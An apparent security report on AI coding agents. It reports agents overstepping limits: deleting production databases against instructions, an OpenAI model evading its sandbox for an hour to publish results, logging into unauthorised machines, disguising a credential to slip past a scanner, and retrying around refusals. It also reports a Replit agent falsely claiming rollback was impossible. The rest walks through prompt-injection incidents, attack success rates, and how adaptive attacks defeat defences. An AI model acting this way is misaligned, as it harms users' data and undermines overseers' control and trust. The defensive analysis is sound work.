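The policy only permits searching for entries in one log, so an agent with this role can't delete a database by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

The narrower token still permits more than the task needs. A GitHub token can't limit write access to a single branch, so the repository needs a rule that prevents direct changes to the main branch. The build pipeline may also run the agent's code as soon as the agent pushes it, so the test jobs should receive no secrets.

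An attacker could still steal data through the agent, because the ticket contains a stranger's text, the log may contain customers' details, and the pull request is public. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, since the task seems to need all three. The developer could instead search the log and give the agent only the relevant lines, with any personal details removed, so that the agent wouldn't need AWS access.

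All of this works only if the agent cannot reach the broader credentials. An agent that runs commands under the developer's normal account can still use the stored `gh` login and AWS keys, no matter which token its MCP server has. The developer therefore has to run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that holds only the narrow credentials. Few people will set that up from scratch for every ticket, but a team can prepare one environment per repository and reuse it with fresh tokens.

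## What damage has occurred outside researchers' tests?

Since mid-2025, companies and investigators have published accounts of real incidents, which look rather different from researchers' demonstrations. Some attackers tried to misuse an agent's connections. Others used malware that changed a coding tool's settings so that the tool would later start the malware. Several of the best-documented losses happened without an attacker, when an agent with access to something important made a bad decision.

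Two real attacks described earlier succeeded. The `postmark-mcp` server copied its users' emails to its publisher, and the unauthorised release of Cline probably began with an issue that an agent read. An attempt on Amazon's coding assistant failed, although it reached an official release.

### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, develops the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code in public on GitHub. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person claiming responsibility for the injected prompt told the news site 404 Media they had submitted a pull request on 13 July 2025 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Four days later, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained the prompt.

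The prompt presented its task as cleaning up a system. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), it told the assistant to delete the user's local files, as well as the stored files, servers and user accounts in their AWS account. The part quoted by Tom's Hardware told the assistant to do this with Amazon's command-line tool and the login profiles on the user's machine, so the attacker didn't need to steal any customer's credentials.

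According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used an overly permissive GitHub token in the extension's build configuration to add code to the repository. The next release automatically included that code and reached customers, but a syntax error kept the code from running. AWS replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0.

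AWS is the only source for the claim that no customer environment changed, but the claim follows from the syntax error, which anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check for. Even without the error, the model might have refused such an obviously destructive request. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, but that figure covers the extension's whole history and is a poor guide to how many people had the bad version.

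### Packages that add an MCP server

In February 2026 the security company Socket reported 19 malicious npm packages, which it called SANDWORM_MODE after a setting in their code. Their names resembled those of popular packages, including `claude-code`, so a developer could install a malicious one by mistyping (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*).

SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes malware whose first stage quickly began collecting npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency keys and sending them to the attacker. A second stage normally waited 48 to 96 hours. The malware also looked for keys to language-model services and registered a malicious MCP server in AI coding assistants such as Cursor.

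This server could use the agent to reach services whose logins the malware itself can't read. Its entry in the assistant's configuration may also remain after the developer deletes the package. Few people would connect the new server with something they had installed several days earlier.

Raj's analysis at Endor Labs confirmed the MCP server, and CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) examined the campaign again in July, so the evidence for it doesn't come from Socket alone. The losses are much less clear, because the code shows what a package tries to steal but not how many developers installed it or whether an agent ever followed the server's instructions. Socket thought the attackers were still testing and developing the malware. The package library has since removed all the known packages.

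### Miasma and the project folder

Miasma is a worm (malware that spreads itself). It steals developers' credentials and uses them to plant copies of itself wherever those credentials allow changes. Coding agents were involved in only some of its infections.

The software company Red Hat was an early victim. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that on 29 May 2026 an attacker used a GitHub account compromised by malware in a Visual Studio Code extension to put malicious code into Red Hat's packages. The attacker also altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the folders. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages in more than 90 versions. The malware ran as soon as npm installed the packages, so that route didn't require an agent.

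Tenable gives a different origin, a stolen developer credential that had sat for seven weeks in data collected by password-stealing malware. Red Hat's finding is probably better informed because it comes from the company's completed investigation, though outsiders can't check it. Security Point Break (2026) reports that, as of early June, Red Hat had found no evidence of harm to customers, partners or its own production systems.

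On 3 June the worm also began writing directly to source repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes this path:

1. Someone, probably using a stolen GitHub token, adds a malicious program to a repository together with settings files for several coding tools.
2. A developer downloads the repository, which is still harmless at this point.
3. The developer opens the folder. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run the program because a settings file tells them to run it at the start of each session. Visual Studio Code runs it as a task on opening the folder, even if the developer uses no agent. For Cursor, the attacker planted a project rule that asks the agent to run the program as part of the set-up.
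4. The program collects credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud accounts, puts them in public repositories that the attacker has created, and uses the stolen tokens to spread.

Only the Cursor route depends on a model following planted text. SafeDep says the program runs with no further interaction once the folder is open. Adversa's TrustFall research showed that Claude Code asks newcomers whether they trust the folder, so SafeDep's claim is most plausible for people who had already worked on the project.

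SafeDep found 123 repositories with the planted Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings. This is a minimum, since GitHub's search doesn't cover every branch. Five belonged to one maintainer, and the worm changed all five within 49 seconds. He lost access to his GitHub account during the incident, so his wife posted the warning.

One of the 123 was Microsoft's `durabletask`, a project for building long-running applications. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, by the security company StepSecurity, describes a malicious change to it on 5 June, after which GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in under two minutes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident compromised all 73. Microsoft said only that it temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". HaystackID notes that the public record doesn't establish whether the disabled repositories contained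 the code that coding agents trigger. SafeDep and StepSecurity found that code in `durabletask`, but it's unclear whether the worm infected the other 72 repositories that GitHub disabled.

By 9 June, Microsoft had told Expert Insights that it had restored all the repositories and notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded the affected content. Nobody has published a count of the developers who lost credentials by opening a folder. The worm left hundreds of public repositories of stolen data. These are good evidence that real thefts occurred, but one victim may account for several repositories. They also don't show whether each theft began with an npm package or an agent's settings.

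On 9 June someone published what they claimed was the complete Miasma toolkit. According to Dataminr, it targets 15 coding agents. Other attackers can now reuse the technique, which will make it harder for investigators to tell who is behind a new case. The planted `AGENTS.md` file that Forever Security reported in October 2026 served a similar purpose, but it worked only if the agent followed its text and registered an MCP server.

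### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, which provides both a coding agent and the database behind the finished product. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of business executives, even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes.

When Lemkin then asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Later the same day, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that it had worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, while an interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says Replit was able to recover it. These accounts agree that the data was recovered, but OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated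 entry in a public incident monitor, records "permanent data loss".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. In a post quoted by NDTV, he promised a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent developing an application would no longer work on its live data.

The agent could delete live data during a period when Lemkin had forbidden changes, and his only safeguard was that instruction. The Stack calls the incident a storm in a teacup, since backups existed and Lemkin had simply believed the model. This is fair about the lasting damage, but the agent still should not have had that access.

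The loss at PocketOS interrupted a working business that makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Some reports give "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

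The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the product for testing. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched the code for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A post on Bubbles explains that the token was meant for adding and removing web domains but could also delete production volumes. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased both.

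The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's admission that a deletion through its API (the interface that programs use) took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions made in other ways, and it extended that delay to the API.

Railway's statements support the main facts of Crane's account. The agent's reasons are less certain. TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026) warns that some details come from the chatbot's own report. A model's explanation of an earlier action is new text and may be wrong, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback. Railway's records could show which token made the request, but not why the agent made it.

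PocketOS's agent could do this without a Railway integration because it could read files and send web requests, and one of those files contained a token that gave it access to Railway.

### A result posted to public GitHub

An agent can also publish something its user wanted to keep internal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

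OpenAI had told the model to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then opened the pull request.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because the content was a training technique and the contest was public. If the request had contained a customer's data, closing it would also have been too late to keep that data private.

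The contest's instructions had much the same effect as planted text, although nobody had written them to deceive the model. They came from a third party, reached the model as part of its working material, and took priority over what its user had said.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the entire task and can stop it. OpenAI then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since then. The whole account comes from OpenAI, but it describes the company's own failure, and the pull request was public.

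### Why broad permissions matter in both kinds of case

A service checks only the credential, not the reason for the request, so Railway's API would still have deleted the PocketOS volume if someone had planted the request in a support ticket. Even without its syntax error, the Amazon Q prompt could not have deleted AWS resources that the user's stored login had no permission to delete.

OpenAI gives a small example from tests of its new safeguards, in which it reran tasks where the model had misbehaved. The model found that a machine it had been using was missing and, without good reason, began logging in to others. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI doesn't explain the failure, but a likely reason is that the employee didn't have permission to access those machines.

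An attacker chooses the most valuable target and usually wants to go unnoticed, while a mistaken agent tends to damage whatever is close to its task. Keeping strangers out of a company's tickets doesn't prevent that second kind of damage. An agent may also bypass a security control when no attacker is involved. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model disguised a credential so that a scanner wouldn't block it, and told its user it was doing so.

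Recovery depends more on the type of loss than on its cause. Replit and Railway could restore the deleted data because copies survived. Nobody can take back a published result or a stolen key, although the key's owner can cancel it. Backups therefore don't protect a company against an agent that leaks data.

### How reliable is the record?

The public evidence is uneven, even within a single case.

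| Case | Access involved | Loss and recovery | Better supported | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Build token to plant the prompt; users' AWS logins to carry it out | No known loss; AWS withdrew the release | The prompt reached customers (AWS and the person claiming responsibility) | How the attacker obtained access; whether the model would have obeyed |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Tokens and keys on developers' machines; a rogue MCP server | Unknown; npm no longer offers the packages | What the code does (Socket, Raj and CrowdStrike) | Number of victims; whether any agent used the server |
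| Miasma, May and June 2026 | GitHub tokens; tool settings that start programs | Stolen credentials; owners must replace them | Planted settings in public repositories (SafeDep and StepSecurity) | Thefts that agents triggered; infections among the 73 Microsoft repositories |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's access to the live database | Deleted records, later restored | The deletion and the recovery (Lemkin and Replit) | Who restored the data |
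| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway token found in a file | About 30 hours of disruption; Railway restored the data | The recovery and the lack of an undo (Crane and Railway) | The agent's reasons |
| OpenAI, reported July 2026 | Slack and public GitHub; OpenAI doesn't identify the credential | Results made public; not reversible | The pull request, which contestants saw | Events inside OpenAI's systems |

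None of these six cases is a confirmed example of the theft researchers demonstrate most often, in which a stranger's ticket or error report leads an agent to send out private data. The Cline release comes closest, but nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. This is some evidence that criminals have found other methods easier so far, but not strong evidence, because such a theft could easily go unnoticed if the agent also completes its task and the logs are as sparse as the NSA found.

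Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they notice. An agent's mistake is embarrassing, and if the data is restored within an hour, there may be little reason to tell outsiders. The public learned of the Replit and PocketOS losses because the customers wrote about them. Investigators could count Miasma's settings files in public repositories, but the same search can't cover companies' private code. The known cases therefore over-represent incidents that happened in public or to people with an audience.

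Incident databases have the same bias. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry relies on press reports and describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened. A count of entries or news stories can also include the same event several times. For example, most of the coverage of PocketOS goes back to Crane's post.

These cases aren't enough to calculate how often connected agents cause damage, because nobody knows what share of incidents is public, and download counts don't show how many agents have similar access. There is also no common unit for counting the cases, because PocketOS is one request at one company, while Miasma is a campaign against many. Even a good count for early 2026 would soon be out of date, because Replit and Railway have closed the gaps involved and attackers now have Miasma's code.

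## How reliably do models and approval prompts stop planted instructions?

A model can stop a planted instruction by refusing to follow it, and a person can stop it by refusing to approve the harmful action. Both checks depend on judgement, unlike a missing permission, which blocks the action whatever the model or person decides. Public incidents can't show how often planted text takes control of an agent. Tests give better figures, but only for the model's refusals.

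### How often attacks succeed against recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the flagship model that the company released in September. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena. The planted text tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money while it was coding, calling tools or operating a computer through its screen. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from April or earlier, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

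OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which writes hostile text to plant in the content an agent reads. Astra failed against 0.21% of these attacks, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they may well do better against it than against a new attacker. For attacks typed straight into a chat, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol a much lower failure rate of about 0.05%, but that figure is a poor guide for a company that connects an agent to its tickets.

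Two further tests used dots, always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September. A dot runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer, and follows up on work through channels such as email and Slack. GPT-Red received the dots' rules on when to ask the user, along with descriptions of their tools. In the first test, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 hostile ones in each of 100 runs, for a total of 16,600 attacks. In the second, GPT-Red carried out 100 series of attacks, in each of which it kept revising a single email in response to what the dot had done, for a total of 2,638 attempts. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in either test.

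Zero successes in 100 series is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per series, if the series are independent. Counting series is safer than counting the 2,638 attempts because attempts within a series resemble each other. OpenAI's human testers, who posed as co-workers and online services, did find weaknesses. OpenAI then changed the rules on asking for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says the remaining attacks usually need a lot of preparation, and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several channels.

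Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, when tested without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Opus 5's attack success rates are therefore a rough upper limit for Opus 5.5 on the same tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

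Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is in some circumstances more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from Opus 5 that developers may need to address. Pasted text is difficult for any model because the application labels it as the user's words, even if the user copied it from a stranger's bug report.

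How well a model resists planted instructions depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. Haiku largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding, but it was weaker than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use. A low attack success rate in coding may therefore not hold once a developer lets the agent click through a cloud provider's website.

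In the table, "not stated" means that the account of the test cited above leaves the detail out.

| Model | Attack | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Up to 15 | No | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's text in outside content | Average per query | Not stated | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Dots, running on Astra | Hostile emails in bulk | 16,600 in 100 runs | They knew the dots' rules | Rules on confirmation; others not stated | 0% |
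| Dots, running on Astra | One email, revised repeatedly | 2,638 in 100 series | Yes | Rules on confirmation; others not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 1 | No | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Up to 15 | No | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Yes | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Yes | Off | 17.8% |
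| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | Yes | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | Yes | On | 57.1% |

These rates can't show which company's model is safer. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI reports 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The companies probably used different attacks or settings, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't comparable either. Comparisons within one company's test are more reliable, and they show rapid improvement. Attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

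### Why a low rate can still fail

An attacker who can submit one bug report can usually submit a hundred. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
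|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

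The likely reason is that an average combines easy and hard cases. If a text always works in five scenarios out of 100 and never works in the others, its success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. A low average can therefore hide a few tasks in which the attack nearly always works. Similarly, if many companies use the same model with the same tools and settings, a text that hijacks one company's agent will probably hijack others.

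An attacker can also learn from each failure and have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, in which case the calculation for independent attempts would underestimate the risk. But a developer who notices the first forged report can block the sender and end the series.

The number of attempts also depends on what the agent reads, since a request to fix all open issues may bring dozens of hostile reports into one session.

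### Attackers who test and revise their text

Testing a model with a fixed set of attacks shows how it handles text written for other targets. A determined attacker will try text on the target product and rewrite whatever fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules.

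Their automated attacks worked much like the method Li and colleagues used to refine poisoned tool descriptions. A program ran several versions of the hostile text against the defended system, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and revised the highest-scoring ones.

The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are the results for several defences against prompt injection:

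| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Scans incoming text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

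Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. One text that defeated Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as a security check that had to come before the user's task. The attacker who targeted Cline used the same idea in an issue title, claiming that Claude needed a helper package before continuing. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such text, because the planted step looks like part of carrying out the request.

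The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had a lot of computing power and could see how the defended system responded. A stranger who files a bug report usually can't watch the victim's agent read it, but they can buy access to the same coding agent and test the attack on their own machine, as Tenet Security did when it used one AI session to attack another.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't comparable between defences, because they followed a different procedure for each. They also tested models from 2025, so we can't infer much from a 96% attack success rate about how Opus 5.5 or Astra would do. The study's main lesson is that stopping nearly all fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence is safe.

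On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search found a working attack in 69%, while the human participants together found one in every scenario. In OpenAI's tests of dots, human testers likewise found weaknesses, while GPT-Red recorded no successes. A company that tests its own agent should therefore also have people attack it, and should tell them how its defences work.

### What scanning the incoming text adds

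Many products add an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags likely attacks before the agent acts on them. Nasr and colleagues got past three of these classifiers, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor), more than 90% of the time. They still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

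Scanners fail when planted instructions look like ordinary business. One note that got through described a new company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file. The note was an attack only because no such policy existed, which the scanner could not check. A stricter scanner would also block genuine policies.

False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. Suppose an agent reads 500 tool results a day, one result in 100,000 is hostile, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. The developer would see about five false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for every real attack. After a few weeks, many developers would switch the scanner off or ignore it.

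The failure rates of the scanner and the model can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If the scanner misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 1% of planted instructions, the combined rate would then be 0.1%. But text that resembles a routine project rule may well get past both. The gain from added safeguards can be modest. With Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards reduced attackers' success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

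### What an approval prompt leaves out

If the model follows a planted instruction, an approval prompt may still stop the action. The prompt typically shows the tool's name and the inputs the model chose, such as a command or the text of a message. Some prompts have hidden part of this information, as when Cursor's dialog left a stolen key out of view.

Even an approval prompt that shows the full command leaves out much of what the developer needs to know. In Tenet's attack through Sentry, the agent tried to run a diagnostic command while fixing an error, which is normal. The command alone didn't show that it came from a forged report, or what the downloaded package would do when run. To find out, the developer would have had to open the report, recognise that a stranger could have written it, and inspect the package. Few people will do that for a command that looks routine.

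Frequent prompts make careful checking even less likely. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that a prompt protects developers only if they check all the details, and that checking every tool call becomes a burden when they use agents heavily. If an agent asked for approval 100 times a day and one request in 20,000 were malicious, a developer would approve harmless requests for about 200 working days before seeing a malicious one, and by then would be in the habit of approving quickly.

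Many products let the developer avoid these interruptions with an "always allow" setting. The setting usually covers a whole tool, but the danger often depends on how the agent uses it. For example, a developer might always allow an agent to post comments because it is working in a private repository. If the permission also covers public repositories, a hijacked agent can publish private code in a comment without asking.

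Approval prompts, however well designed, don't protect people who approve everything automatically. Zhao and colleagues cite figures showing that this habit is about twice as common among experienced users as among new ones. Experienced users may have grown tired of the prompts, but they may also be better at choosing tasks that are safe to run unsupervised.

The share of approval prompts that developers accept is a limited measure of how carefully they review them, because even a careful developer will accept nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into ordinary work and count how many the developers reject.

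### Letting another model approve

Vendors now let a model, instead of the developer, review the agent's actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second model assesses certain commands that the agent tries to run outside its sandbox. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

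A model that reviews the agent's actions can flag a dangerous one however the attacker worded the instruction, which is an advantage over scanning incoming text. Unlike a person answering approval prompts, it also doesn't get tired. But it has to infer what the user authorised, which is often unclear. If it reads the same tickets and documents as the agent, planted text may influence it too.

OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots by editing records of its employees' work so that an action was no longer permitted. It made 30 cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, destructive actions and misuse of credentials. The reviewer generally did well, but somewhat less so when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how many the reviewer would block. Both measures are necessary because a reviewer that blocked everything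 would catch every attack. OpenAI designed the cases to be difficult, but they don't show what would happen if an attacker repeatedly revised an action to get it past the reviewer.

A block also helps only if the agent accepts it. In a test that began just after Auto-review had refused a request, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited a gap in Auto-review's setup. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. When the obstacle was a warning or an "access denied" error from the system it was working in, Astra looked for another way to do the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without other safeguards that might have stopped the agent.

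Astra may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, its written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done.

### Prompts for rare, irreversible actions

Developers are more likely to pay attention to each approval prompt if they see fewer of them. Prompts are best suited to actions that are rare in normal work and hard to undo, such as deleting a production database, publishing a package or sending money. An extra minute spent checking one of these actions is minor compared with the possible damage.

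OpenAI has some evidence that asking the user at such moments works. It gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested the policy in simulated workplace software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. The tests therefore measure the agents' mistakes more than their resistance to attacks. The table gives the share of unwanted outcomes.

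| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol most with transactions and destructive actions, which are easy to recognise as needing approval. It helped Sol less with data leaks, and didn't help Astra with them at all. An agent can leak data through an ordinary message or web request that shows no obvious sign of needing approval.

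This policy is only text that the model is supposed to follow, so planted text that overrides the user's request might also make the model skip the confirmation. For the most damaging actions, the application or service should require approval itself, even if the model doesn't ask for it. Each approval should cover only the action on the screen, because agents can carry permissions over from one task to the next. OpenAI tested dots on a series of tasks with changing limits. The share of runs with a moderate breach of those limits rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten.

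The wording of an approval prompt matters too. In the PocketOS case, a prompt that showed only the agent's request to Railway, with an identifier for the storage volume, could easily have looked like part of the cleanup in the test environment. A prompt worded "Delete the production database and all its backups" would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

This approach is less effective against theft, because coding agents make web requests all the time and a single one can carry a stolen key. Asking the user to approve every request would bring back approval fatigue, and limiting prompts to suspicious requests would depend on the same kind of classifier that adaptive attackers have learned to fool.

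## Which designs limit the damage once an agent has been fooled?

Some defences still work after the model has followed a planted instruction unnoticed. They remove something the attack needs, whether the source of hostile text, the private data or the sink. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

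### Separate sessions and the Rule of Two

The easiest defence is to keep outsiders' text and private data in different sessions, where a session is one run of the agent with its own record of the work. The agent reads public bug reports in one session, with no access to private repositories or customer data. It then works on the private code in a fresh session, without reading the reports. If a report contains hostile instructions, the only session that reads them has no private data to leak.

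The weak point is the handover, because the second session needs a description of the bug. If the first session writes a free-text summary, a planted instruction may survive in it, as when Sentry's own AI repeated a fake fix to a coding agent. A form with fixed fields, such as the affected page and the browser, is safer but loses detail. The developer can also read the report and type the request themselves, which takes more time. The sessions also need separate folders, because in a shared one the first could leave an instruction file for the second, as was possible in OpenAI's workflow for duplicate issues.

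Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a team can apply to any session. Its example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the rule, which allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
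- It can change state or communicate externally.

The email assistant has all three. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that an agent needing all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta's rule is easy to apply because a developer can check it against a list of connections before the task starts. But its diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety for coding agents. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can push code to a public repository has only two of the properties, yet if hijacked it could add malicious code that the project's users then install. An agent that has production access but reads no text from outsiders also satisfies the rule, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was in roughly that position. The rule is meant only to prevent the worst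 consequences of prompt injection, which include the malicious code but not the PocketOS deletion.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can access. If it contains only the project folder, a hijacked agent can't read the developer's SSH keys or stored logins. A list of permitted outgoing connections blocks other routes for sending data out, such as the web request in Zenity's attack through Jira.

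The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, a program that passes on permitted requests and blocks the rest. It also recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features. These measures slow work down. A build fails when it needs a site that isn't on the proxy's list of permitted sites, and someone has to review each request to add one.

An attacker can still steal data through a permitted domain, because the domain name doesn't show whose account will receive it. For example, GitHub hosts both the company's repositories and the attacker's, so planted text could give the agent a token for the attacker's account and tell it to upload the stolen data there. If a proxy checks only domain names, the upload would look like any other encrypted connection to GitHub. In the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, the attacker didn't need a separate account,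 because the agent committed the credentials to the victim's public repository.

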